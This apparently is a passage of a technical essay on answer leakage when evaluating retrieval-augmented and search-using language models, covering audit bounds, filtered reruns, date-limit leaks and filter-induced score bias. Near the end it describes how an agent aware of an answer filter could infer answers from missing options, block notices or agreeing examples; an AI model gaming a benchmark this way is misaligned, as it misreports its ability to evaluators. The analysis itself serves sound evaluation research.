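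An audit with no matches sets an upper limit on the share of questions that have one. If that share is r, the chance of finding no matches in n randomly chosen questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

After 100 checks with no matches, the true share of matches could still be about 3%. This limit applies only to first examples, because the audit checked only those. If later examples match at the same rate, independently of one another, the limit for a problem with 5.9 examples is 1 − (1 − r)^5.9, where r is the limit for first examples. The table gives both limits, calculated without the approximation.

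| Problems checked, with no matches | Limit for the first example | Limit for any of 5.9 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 59% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3.5% |

So even a clean audit of 100 first examples would leave room for matches on 16% of the problems, which is more than the 14-point gain. Later examples might match more often than the first, because each search includes the model's latest provisional answer, and that answer is more likely to be right as the model goes on. (A model that already has the right answer gains less from seeing it again, though.)

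These are upper limits, and the true figure is probably a good deal lower. The forbidden sets make up between 0.06% and 1.9% of the store. If the search ignored answers, a problem with 5.9 examples would get one with a matching answer between 0.4% and 11% of the time, and only the most common answers would approach 11%. The search does favour similar problems, but the similarity limit had already removed the closest ones. Singh and colleagues are probably right that *ThinkRetrieve* didn't get most of its gain by copying final answers, but the filtered rerun is only weak evidence for this.

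### Gains that come from neither copying nor the example's method

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain reflects "structural" similarity, meaning that the model learns from how a similar problem was solved. Ruling out copied answers doesn't establish this, because the system might also help in ways unrelated to the examples' content.

One test of this replaced the similar solved problems with random ones. On AIME 2025, random examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 22.2% to 27.8%, a gain of 5 correct answers, compared with 12 for similar examples. For Qwen3.5-2B, random examples lowered the score by about two points. Each score comes from 90 attempts, so neither result is very reliable. But similar examples beat random ones for every model on every benchmark, so relevance does seem to matter.

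The same kind of bound suggests that something besides the examples probably helps Qwen3-4B with *ThinkRetrieve* beat the baseline at the smallest budget, 2,000 tokens. The model received an average of 0.1 examples per problem, so at most about one problem in ten received any. On 15.5% of problems, *ThinkRetrieve* was right and the baseline was wrong, and the reverse happened on 3.5%, for a net gain of 12 points. For the examples to explain that gain, nearly every problem that received one would have had to turn from wrong to right, even allowing for rounding in the 0.1. The rest of the gain may come from the way the system ends the reasoning and asks for an answer.

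*What changes when retrieval waits for reasoning?*, a web page demonstrating the system, proposes an experiment that varies the search query and where the examples are placed. It also calls for further controls to separate the effect of query quality from that of extra model calls.

### Removing questions instead of entries

Another way to check for copying is to drop the questions whose answers appear in the retrieved or stored text and score the rest. This resembles an answer filter but measures something different.

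Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, studied agents that answer questions about long documents. The agents looked at images of the pages and wrote short notes. To test the notes, the researchers had a second model answer the questions from them alone. It got 151 of 500 questions right using the agents' own notes and 224 (44.8%) using notes that GPT-4o, a stronger model, had written from the correct pages.

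GPT-4o might have written the answers in its notes, so Zhou and colleagues dropped every question for which the notes contained the gold answer, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. The second model had answered 98 of the remaining 304 questions correctly, or 32.2%. They conclude that exact copies of the answer don't explain all of the second model's successes, and they warn that the 32.2% isn't comparable with the score on the full set.

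They are right to warn about this. The score fell by 12.6 points, although the second model didn't change any answers. By subtraction, it had got 126 of the 196 dropped questions right, or 64.3%. Copying may explain part of that high figure, but it is also easier to take notes for a question when the answer is in plain view on the page. The bound q doesn't apply here because dropping questions changes which questions the score averages over. Comparing the 32.2% on the remaining questions with the 30.2% that the agent's own notes achieved on all 500, and concluding that GPT-4o's notes hardly helped, would be just as misleading.

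Some of the 98 successes may still be copies, because the filter looks only for the exact string of the gold answer, while the benchmark's scorer accepts numbers within 1% of it and gives credit for roughly similar text. Deleting the answers from the notes and asking the second model again would have kept all 500 questions in the comparison. The drawback is that a good note often should contain the answer.

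In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues used a more informative version of the same approach for RETRO. They split the test documents into chunks of up to 64 tokens. For each chunk, they found the ten closest passages in the training data and measured the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then plotted the model's prediction error against the maximum overlap allowed. A stricter limit excluded more test chunks but did not change the database.

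On two of three datasets, the error rose as the overlap limit became stricter, and it rose faster for RETRO than for an ordinary model without retrieval, so RETRO was making more use of leaked text. On the third, which consists of article summaries that weren't in the database, RETRO's advantage stayed constant. RETRO also kept an advantage on the other two when no chunk shared more than about eight consecutive tokens with its neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that leakage explained only a modest part of the gains.

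Each point on such a curve covers a different set of chunks, so some of the rise may come from harder text. The ordinary model is a useful comparison because at each point it is scored on those same chunks. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem in their three filter settings by removing passages from the retrieval results and scoring the same test documents each time.

The curve also ends at eight tokens, and shorter overlaps may matter. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* analyzed a smaller version of RETRO token by token. Retrieval reduced the overall error by 11%, almost entirely on tokens that also appeared in the retrieved text. On other tokens, it made predictions slightly worse on balance. A chunk that passes the eight-token limit can contain many shorter overlaps, so the remaining advantage may have come from copying single words and short phrases.

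That weakens but doesn't refute the conclusion Borgeaud and colleagues drew from their results under the strictest filtering. The smaller version used about 2.5% as much data as the original, and taking the right name from a relevant passage is arguably what retrieval is for.

### A rerun that could detect copying

A better test would compare the same questions under conditions that differ only in whether the answer is available. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, although they studied whether stored memories help, not whether answers leak. They gave a language model each question twice, with the same four unrelated memories in its context, and added the memory under study only one of those times. They compared questions whose answer the memory contained with similar questions whose answer it didn't. Adding the memory raised accuracy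 by 33 points more on the first group than on the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 46.

To test an answer filter, researchers could run the same questions three times, with the same model, seeds and number of retrieved entries:

- **Open run:** nothing is hidden.
- **Filtered run:** the filter hides entries that share the gold answer.
- **Control run:** for each entry that the filter would hide, the program hides a randomly chosen entry that is about equally similar to the question but has a different answer.

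The control is needed because close matches make good examples, so hiding one can lower the score even when no answer leaks. Subtracting the filtered score from the control score removes that effect and leaves an estimate of how much the matching answers contributed. An exact copy of a test question won't have an equally similar counterpart with a different answer, so researchers would have to report those cases separately.

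Yang and colleagues didn't run a control with irrelevant text of the same length, and they acknowledge that they can't separate every effect of adding text. Those effects could be large. When they paired memories with randomly chosen questions, adding the memory corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and made 14.5% of the right ones wrong. A few of those memories contained the answer, so the figures are upper limits.

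Researchers should also do all the runs in one session. Yang and colleagues sent the same 1,124 requests twice, a day apart, with random sampling turned off, and 82 of the results (7.3%) changed. If such changes are equally likely in either direction, they would move a score on 100 problems by about 2.7 points (one standard deviation), even without a filter. A leak that raised the score by one point would be too small to detect against that variation. *ThinkRetrieve* samples its text at random, so its scores probably vary more.

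The result should come with q and a confidence interval. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the filter changes what the system retrieves for 40 of them, so q is 8%. The system gets 9 of the 40 right only in the control run and 3 right only in the filtered run. The estimated effect on the altered questions is

(9 − 3) / 40 = 15 points

with a standard error of

√(9 + 3 − 6²/40) / 40 = 8.3 points

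The 95% interval is roughly −1 to 31 points. Multiplying by q gives an effect on the whole score of 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.5. Leaked final answers are therefore unlikely to have added more than about 2.5 points, though this doesn't establish that there was a leak. If the system had gained 14 points from retrieval, copying leaked answers couldn't explain most of the gain. Singh and colleagues already use a paired test to compare *ThinkRetrieve* with the baseline, and could have applied it to the filter too.

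An unchanged score means less when most of the altered questions are too hard or too easy to show a difference. When Yang and colleagues paired memories with questions without checking for relevance, the model failed with and without the memory in about 80% of cases, so those cases could not distinguish a useful memory from a useless one.

It also helps to show that the test can detect copying. Yang and colleagues planted a unique code in some memories, and the model recovered it in all 22 trials. When the code was absent, the model produced it in none of 17 trials. For an answer filter, a team could plant copies of a few test questions with wrong answers. A model that gives a planted wrong answer has very probably copied it, whereas it might have worked out a correct one itself.

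For *ThinkRetrieve*, q would be easy to find without running the model again. The model's recorded reasoning includes the examples, and Singh and colleagues have already built the forbidden sets. The remaining step would be to count the problems in the unfiltered run that received an example from their own forbidden set.

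## Leaks that the filter lets through

Counting how often a system retrieves forbidden entries measures only the leaks that the filter can detect. In the baker example, the basic rule missed three entries that gave away the answer. The rule compares strings, so it can't catch an answer that reaches the model without a matching string.

### The same answer in different forms

The gold answer to the sin⁷x question is 35/64, which equals 0.546875 exactly. A filter that compares text treats the two as different answers unless its normaliser converts fractions to decimals. Searching the whole entry for 35/64 may not help either. The cos⁷θ problem that Singh and colleagues' system retrieved depends on an identity that a solver could write as

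cos⁷θ = (35 cos θ + 21 cos 3θ + 7 cos 5θ + cos 7θ) / 64

The first coefficient is 35/64, but the string "35/64" doesn't appear anywhere.

Answers in words vary just as much. In the search logs that Pang and colleagues published, a copy of BrowseComp gives one answer as "1988-96", while the agent's reply has "from 1988 to 1996". In another log, a shop's name has an accent in the PDF of a research paper but not in the search extract from it. The NFKC conversion used for *MixtureVitae* keeps accents, so it wouldn't make the two spellings match.

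A language-model judge can allow for such differences if its instructions mention them. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses one to check whether hints for maths problems give away the answer. The judge must flag any value or expression mathematically equivalent to the gold answer, which should cover 0.546875. But it is also instructed not to solve the problem, so it would probably pass a hint that leaves only one subtraction to do.

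Paraphrased answers are harder for a program to detect. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's written reasoning carries over to other models, looks for the point where the reasoning first reveals the answer. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, a program searches for the number. For the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, the study needed a language-model judge, because the text might give the answer as an option, a paraphrase or a structured solution. ZebraLogic answers are grids, and a second judge tracks which cells the reasoning has revealed. A text could reveal all but one of the cells without containing the complete gold answer.

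An entry can also contain the answer in encoded form. A line such as "17 C, 18 A" gives away the answers to two multiple-choice questions to an agent that knows their numbers, even without the wording of the correct options. The solutions in OpenBlock's agent were encrypted, as is BrowseComp's published answer key, so a search for a plain-text answer would find nothing in either. To catch such leaks by matching, a filter would have to decode everything the agent can decode, and an agent that can run programs can decode a lot.

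### Answers spread over several entries

Filters usually judge each entry separately. Suppose a trivia test asks how old a composer was when she died, and the gold answer is 61. One page says she was born in January 1902 and another says she died in December 1963. Neither page contains 61, so the filter can let both through, and a model with no prior knowledge of the composer can calculate the answer from the two dates.

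Memory stores can leak in a similar way. Suppose an agent has already tried a four-option question three times, and the store holds a note from each attempt recording that the grader rejected A, B or D. None of the notes contains the correct option, C, but the agent can infer it by elimination. *ReasoningBank* also keeps notes on failed attempts, though they are less reliable than a grader's verdicts would be.

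Splitting documents into entries creates more gaps in the filter. Suppose the program that builds the store cuts entry A, the exact copy of the baker question, between the question and its solution. Dammu's rule would then keep both halves, because neither contains both the question's wording and its answer. A model that retrieves both halves would still receive the question with its solution.

Sometimes the entry is the question's source passage but does not include the official answer, or label. If the label for a PubMedQA question is "yes", an abstract can settle the question by concluding that a treatment reduced mortality, without containing the word "yes".

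The evidence on how much this kind of leak helps is mixed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tracked the steps at which an agent retrieved a question's wording or context without its answer. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 14% of the time just before such a step and 26% on the next, a rise of 12 points compared with 60 after an explicit answer. Final accuracy was lower on questions with only this kind of leak (62%) than on questions where the agent had met only suspicious web addresses (84%). Again, the agent may have searched this way mainly when it was struggling.

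On four of the five benchmarks with enough data to test this, an agent that had retrieved the question's wording was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the explicit answer on any later step. These results mostly concern copies of the question, because the detector measured shared wording. It would usually miss a source article that covers the same facts in different words.

### Near-copies and solution traces

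Entry C, the baker question with 5 trays instead of 3, got past every rule except the embedding rule. Yet its solution, "5 × 8 = 40, and half of 40 is 20", gives the gold answer if the 5 is changed to 3 and the arithmetic is redone.

Singh and colleagues' store contains a more interesting case. Their similarity limit just barely kept a problem that asks for c and d in sin³θ = c sin 3θ + d sin θ. They describe it as procedural guidance that doesn't reveal the test answer. But a solution that uses the binomial theorem finds d from the number of ways to choose 1 item out of 3, divided by a power of 2:

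d = C(3, 1) / 2² = 3/4

For the test question, the same line with 7 as the power gives

d = C(7, 3) / 2⁶ = 35/64

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity filter can't rule out pairs of problems that are worded differently but solved by the same procedure. A model that copies the method from one problem has very little left to work out in the other. Whether such a pair counts as a leak depends on what the benchmark is meant to test, as with the divisors of 360 and 720.

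Near-copies can also lower a score. Singh and colleagues found that when a stored solution differed from the test problem in an important way, their system could confidently reach the wrong answer. The score from a filtered rerun that lets near-copies through therefore includes both the gains and the losses they cause.

A published solution trace records another agent's attempt at the same question, and it reveals a different kind of method. In one of Pang and colleagues' cases, an agent opened a file on GitHub containing another model's search steps and found the answer there. In another, an agent opened evaluation logs that listed an earlier system's answer and whether it was correct.

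An answer filter could hide the passages that contain the answer, but much of a trace consists of search queries, useful sources and abandoned ideas. The next agent can use these to work out where to look. Knowing where to look is most of the task on BrowseComp, so a trace with its answer removed may still be a serious leak.

Pang and colleagues point out that opening such a file doesn't prove that it changed the agent's answer. The agent that answered "from 1988 to 1996" had found those years in independent sources before it searched for the benchmark's copy of the question.

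### Date limits have the same weakness

Researchers who test forecasting on past events often use a search engine's date limit as their filter. Like an answer filter, a date limit screens pages by an easily checked feature, which may not reflect what the pages reveal.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this with 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran them on Google and DuckDuckGo with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for only 389 questions. Another language model, which knew the outcome, scored each page from 0 to 4 for information from after the cut-off. A score of 3 meant a major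 clue, and 4 meant the page revealed the answer.

About a third of the pages contained later information. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major leakage (a score of 3 or 4), and 41% had at least one page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Some of these pages had an early publication date but had changed since. For a question about North Korean missile tests that opened in 2021, Google returned a database first published in 2017 whose owners added launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its main text but a sidebar link to a story about a December 2023 launch. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date printed on the page wouldn't have caught the leak.

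A page can leak an answer by omission. For the question "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?", Google returned a detailed timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no. A string filter would miss this leak because no sentence on the page states the answer.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score. If pᵢ is the probability the system gives to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then over N questions

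Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The experiment used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page found through Google that revealed the answer. The forecasting model was given different groups of pages.

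| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Pages with major leakage or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Only pages that reveal the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

On average, the clean pages didn't help. With them, the model did about as well as someone who always answers 50%, although a minority of bad forecasts raised its mean squared error well above the median. Based on the square root of the median, the model typically gave about 70% to what actually happened when it had no pages, and about 88% when it had leaked pages.

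The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on an ordinary test. Every question had a direct leak, and the model received the leaked pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally accompany them. The judge also had access to the outcomes when it chose the pages, so it may have included some that supported the correct answer only by chance. Still, a fall from 0.242 to 0.108 is large and would be hard to explain if most of the flagged pages were harmless.

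Pages that each reveal part of an answer can also reveal all of it together. El Lahib and colleagues' scoring guide gives the example of a question about whether two countries will both ratify a treaty. A page showing that one of them has ratified it scores only 3. Two such pages, one for each country, would settle the question, though neither would score 4.

Leakage was also worse for older questions. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. A date limit that works tolerably for a new test will probably let through more later information each year as websites update their old pages.

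### OracleProto and its leak rate of 1.37%

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, added a check on content. After the search service has applied its date limit, a language model reads each result and removes any that mention something later than the cut-off, including scheduled events and speculation. It also removes unclear cases. The model is given the result and the cut-off date, but not the question or its answer.

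In a comparison on 300 forecasting questions, four models scored 41 to 45 out of 100 without retrieval, 72 to 73 with retrieval and only the date limit, and 56 to 61 when the content check was added. The content check lowered scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. Both retrieval conditions used the same saved search results, so changes in the search engine can't explain the drop. Not all of it comes from leaks, because the check also removes harmless material such as published schedules.

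Ma and colleagues then looked for leaks that survived both filters. They drew a random sample of 10,000 retained results and had GPT 6.1 Sol flag any that reported an event after the cut-off. It flagged 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results it had not flagged.

The human check is good evidence that false alarms didn't inflate the 1.37%, but weaker evidence about missed leaks. The reviewers found none in 1,000 unflagged results. By the 3/n rule used earlier for *ThinkRetrieve*, up to about 0.3% of the 9,863 unflagged results could still be leaks, or roughly 30 more. The true rate in the sample could then be nearly 1.7%, and GPT 6.1 Sol could have missed almost a fifth of the leaks. Even this limit assumes that the reviewers would recognise a leak that GPT 6.1 Sol had overlooked. Ma and colleagues say that the check doesn't establish what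 share of all the leaks GPT 6.1 Sol found.

The 1.37% also differs from the share of results that reveal an answer, because it includes any later event, even one unrelated to the question, and leaves out answers published before the cut-off. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was June 8, so the filter correctly followed its rule and allowed pages from June 7. One of those pages was a race report that named all three drivers, so the question was no longer a forecast. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at its low reasoning setting retrieved the report and was right in all three attempts. At its default setting, it gave the same wrong answer all three times, and it didn't search in the attempt that Ma and colleagues examined.

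### A low rate per result can be a high rate per question

A leak rate of 1.37% sounds small, but an agent reads many results for each question. Let r be the chance that one retained result leaks and n the number of results the agent reads. If leaks occur independently, the chance that none of the results leaks is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

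In OracleProto, an agent can make four searches that return five results each. The filter keeps about 40% of these 20 results, or around eight. The table gives the chance of a leak for eight results and for longer searches.

| Leak rate per result, r | 8 results | 20 results | 100 results | 500 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
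| 1.37% | 10% | 24% | 75% | 99.9% |

Some agents could realistically read 500 results. Pang and colleagues' search tool returns ten results at a time, and they allow up to 500 steps per attempt, so an agent could reach that number in 50 searches. Suppose that 1% of unfiltered results leak and a filter catches 83% of those leaks, as the detector for explicit answers did in a human check on Medbullets. About 0.17% of the remaining results then leak, and an agent that reads 500 of them has a 57% chance of seeing at least one leak.

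Leaks aren't independent, because an agent may retrieve the same page several times, and some questions have many copies online while others have none. Leaks therefore tend to cluster on certain questions, which makes the share of affected questions lower than the formula predicts. If every question has n results, that share is between r, when the leaks fall on as few questions as possible, and n × r, when no question has more than one leak.

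*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports counts that can be used to test the assumption, though for search steps instead of results. On MedMCQA, the detector found an explicit answer on 2.3% of steps, and the agent took an average of 15.9 steps per question. The formula predicts that 31% of questions would be affected, and the actual figure was 24%. The prediction was also too high on the other five benchmarks, usually by less. Using the average number of steps also raises the prediction a little when some searches are much longer than others. The formula is still much closer to the actual figure than the rate per step, which would suggest that only about one question in 40 was affected.

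The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. El Lahib and colleagues' judge read about 99 Google pages per question. If it had wrongly marked 0.3% of clean pages as revealing the answer, 26% of questions would have had at least one false alarm. People checked 134 of its scores, too few to detect such a low error rate, so the 41% figure for direct answers on Google could be noticeably too high. The fall in the Brier score suggests that many of those leaks were real, but it can't confirm the exact percentage.

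### Answers already in the model's weights

A retrieval filter controls only the text a system retrieves. The model may already have the answer in its weights, in which case even a perfect filter cannot prevent the leak.

Pang and colleagues tested this by giving models BrowseComp questions in a single turn, without access to the web or local files. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly. A group of open models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. If the test covered all 1,266 questions, GPT-5.5 answered up to about 350 correctly and the open models averaged about 19.

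Pang and colleagues class this as internal leakage, but the test can't show how GPT-5.5 learned the answers. It may have learned them from copies of the benchmark in its training data, or from other sources, since BrowseComp asks about public facts. Either way, those questions no longer require the long search that the benchmark is meant to measure. Pang and colleagues suggest that a strong model could also guess a candidate that fits part of the question and then search only to confirm it. Questions answered this way wouldn't necessarily be among the 28%, because the model might need the search to choose between several guesses.

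Memorized answers affect an absolute score more than a comparison. *ThinkRetrieve* and its baseline used the same models, so any MATH-500 answers in the weights were available to both. Those answers could partly explain why both scored around 90%, but they can't easily explain the difference between the two scores.

Forecasting researchers try to avoid the problem by using only questions about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. Ma and colleagues apply this rule to every model they test, but they rely on recorded dates and acknowledge that they can't use them to verify what the weights contain. Prompting can't replace the rule, because earlier studies they cite found that models don't reliably return to an earlier state of knowledge when given a past date or asked to ignore known outcomes.

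## Useful entries that the filter removes, and the effect of consulting the answer key

An answer filter can distort a score in two ways, even when it catches every leak or the store contains none. It hides harmless entries that happen to share the gold answer, including good examples and, in some tasks, the evidence itself. It also uses the gold answer to decide what to hide, so the text a system retrieves depends on the answer the system is supposed to work out.

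### Same answer, different question

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often test questions in three factual benchmarks share an answer with a training question without being the same question. A program counted answer overlap, where some training question has the same answer as the test question. Three experts checked 1,000 test questions per benchmark by hand for question overlap, where a training question is also a paraphrase of the test question.

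| Benchmark | Answer overlap | Question overlap | Share of answer matches with no duplicate question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% | 49% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% | 53% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% | 53% |

The last column follows from the other two. If the retrieval store held the training questions, an answer filter would hide at least one entry for nearly two thirds of the Natural Questions test set. About half of those test questions have no duplicate in the training set, so the filter would hide only different questions that have the same answer. The shared answers include "8", "2011", "India" and "David Bowie". TriviaQA accepts an average of 13.7 forms of each answer, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, which probably helps to explain its higher overlap. A filter that matches every form the grader accepts will catch more leaks, but it will also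 remove more entries that are not leaks.

Those entries are of little use to a system that only copies answers. Lewis and colleagues built a system that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer. On Natural Questions, it correctly answered 69.4% of the test questions with a duplicate, 7.0% of those with only a matching answer, and none of the rest. Given the shares in the table, duplicates contributed 22.6 points to its overall score and all other questions contributed 2.2. Hiding the duplicates alone would therefore have stopped about nine tenths of the successful copying.

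The harm from removing a useful entry depends on how useful the next-ranked entry is. A large bank of maths problems may hold another example that is nearly as good, but an agent with forty notes from its own past work may have nothing else relevant.

### When the hidden text is the evidence

In lookup tasks, the filter removes the material the system is supposed to find. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) examined 20 Natural Questions items for which one of the top three retrieved passages contained the gold answer. The passage gave no real evidence for the answer in 30% of cases, so a string filter would have hidden real evidence in the other 70%. Twenty questions is a tiny sample, but it is unsurprising that most passages containing the answer also support it.

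Zhou and colleagues applied a string filter to notes on long documents, and it has the same problem, because every note behind the questions the filter dropped cites a page that the benchmark lists as evidence.

A language-model judge can be more selective, and *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* measured how selective its own judge was. The 300 hand-labelled tool calls mentioned earlier came from one run of GPT-5.4 on 61 forecasting questions. Turned into error rates, the results are:

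| Tool | Harmless calls blocked | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 4 of 124 (3.2%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Opened pages | 14 of 109 (12.8%) | 0 of 41 (0%) |

With only 41 leaks in the page sample, the true miss rate could still be about 7%.

One missed leak concerned the film at the top of the weekly US box office chart. A search result was dated 2019, but its extract listed the films for the weekend of March 13–15, 2026, with the correct answer, *Hoppers*, in first place. One blocked page was a *Variety* article that predicted the Oscar nominations two days before the Academy announced them. The question was whether *Bugonia* would get a Best Picture nomination. *Variety* correctly predicted that it would, and the judge blocked the page for strongly implying the answer.

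The paper argues that over-blocking is the safer mistake, because a missed leak gives the agent the answer and ends its reasoning, while a blocked page only makes it search longer. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent went on to find similar predictions elsewhere. The argument is good for popular topics on the open web, where many sites carry the same information, but weaker for a small store or an obscure question with one useful source.

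Over-blocking can also raise a score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe an article that pointed to the wrong outcome before its publisher updated it. A filter discards the whole page because of the update, so the system under test never sees the misleading version. A forecaster working at the time would have read that version and might have believed it.

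In the *Bugonia* case, the judge had the correct answer, yes, and blocked an article that predicted yes. If *Variety* had left the film off its list, the article would have pointed to the wrong answer, and the same rule would presumably have let it through. Applied consistently, such a rule removes correct forecasts and keeps wrong ones. The correlation between filtered and live scores doesn't rule this out, because it can stay high even when every system's score is too low.

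### Two labels and a vote

The bias is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a system finds the five most similar solved questions and gives their majority answer. If the gold answer to a question is yes, and three of the five similar questions have the answer yes, the system is right.

Once switched on, the answer filter hides every entry that ends in yes, the gold answer. The next most similar entries that end in no move up, and the vote is 5–0 for no. If the gold answer were no, the filter would hide every entry that ends in no, and the vote would be 5–0 for yes. The system therefore gets every question wrong, no matter how good its search is or how clean its store is.

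A system that gives the opposite of whatever it retrieves would get every question right without reading the questions. The same filter can therefore produce a score of 0% or 100% regardless of the system's ability.

Statisticians have a milder version of this problem. In leave-one-out cross-validation, researchers with N labelled samples train a model on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for every sample. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, proved that the procedure leaks the label. If the labels are 0 or 1 with mean μ, then leaving out sample j, whose label is yⱼ, changes the training mean to

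μ₋ⱼ = (μN − yⱼ) / (N − 1)

With five 1s and five 0s, leaving out a 1 gives a mean of 4/9 and leaving out a 0 gives 5/9. The training mean is always lower when the hidden label is 1.

Austin and colleagues scored models by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen 1 above a randomly chosen 0, which is 0.5 for guessing. A dummy model that returned only the negative of the training mean scored a perfect 1.0. Ordinary models tend to predict values near the training mean, so the leak lowers their scores. On random data, logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, averaged 0.23, which is worse than guessing.

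The remedy for leave-one-out is to also remove one randomly chosen sample with the opposite label each time, which keeps the training mean constant. This brought both models back to about 0.5. An answer filter can have a much larger effect than leave-one-out because it removes every entry with the gold label, not just a single sample. The remedy also doesn't transfer well to answer filters. If the filter hid every yes in a yes-or-no store, balancing the store would mean hiding every no as well, which would leave it empty.

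The labels of similar examples influence a language model's answer, though not by simple majority vote. *Z-ICL* (2022) calls this influence the copying effect. When the prompt included an example identical to the test input, models gave that example's label in most cases. *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that ordinary retrieval returned examples with the test item's gold label 30.9% of the time. A method that raised this to 44.2% also performed better, and the paper attributes the improvement to the extra matches. An answer filter would reduce the share of matching examples to zero.

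A lower score in a filtered rerun is therefore weak evidence of leakage when there are few possible labels. The control run proposed earlier, which hides equally similar entries with other answers, doesn't solve this because it keeps entries that have the right label but don't leak the answer. The difference between the two runs therefore includes the influence of those entries as well as any copying.

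### The missing option

On a four-option question, the filter can reveal the answer by hiding only the entries that end in the correct letter. Suppose the store holds equal numbers of entries ending in A, B, C and D, and the letters are unrelated to the questions. If the gold answer is C, the filter hides every entry ending in C. If the retrieved entries then end in B, A, D, A and B, the answer is C, the only letter missing.

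A system could exploit this by choosing at random among the letters that don't appear. With k retrieved entries, the chance that all three remaining letters turn up is

1 − 3(2/3)ᵏ + 3(1/3)ᵏ

and the system is then certain of the answer. If only two letters turn up it has a one-in-two chance, and if only one does, one in three. The accuracy figures below combine these cases.

| Entries retrieved, k | All three wrong letters appear | Accuracy without reading the question | Accuracy of copying a retrieved letter |
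|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 22% | 59% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 95% | 97% | 0% |

Without the filter, both strategies would score 25%. A model answering a single question probably wouldn't notice that a letter is missing from the examples, but an agent that records which of its answers the grader accepted might, since choosing the missing letter would score very well.

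A visible sign of blocking can leak the answer in the same way. In the Time Machine, an agent that tries to open a blocked page gets a notice that access is restricted. If the page's title predicts a nomination for *Bugonia*, an agent that knows how the filter works could take the notice as a hint that the prediction was right. The filter removes search results without a notice, but it doesn't replace them. In one search about Apple's share price, it removed four of ten results, and the short list was a sign that something was missing.

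### A guess in the search query

The bias is subtler when the search query includes the model's provisional answer, as in *ThinkRetrieve*. In the earlier question about how many divisors 360 has, the gold answer is 24. The stored solution for 504 also ends in 24, while the one for 720 ends in 30.

Suppose the model's first guess is 24, which is correct. The search then favors entries that end in 24, such as the one for 504, but the filter removes them. The model instead gets the solution for 720 and the instruction to check its work, and may become less confident in its answer.

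If the model miscounts and guesses 30, the search favours the solution for 720, which also ends in 30. The filter doesn't hide this solution because 30 is not the correct answer, so the model finds an example that matches its mistake. Retrieved examples can therefore support a wrong guess in this way, but never a right one.

Removing useful entries could lower the score, but a system that knew about the filter could use it to identify wrong guesses. If a retrieved example agrees with the system's guess, the guess must be wrong, because the filter would have removed the example if the guess were right. Suppose a system guesses correctly on 600 of 1,000 questions, and a retrieved example agrees with one in five of its wrong guesses. By dropping its guess whenever an example agrees, the system would discard 80 wrong answers and no right ones.

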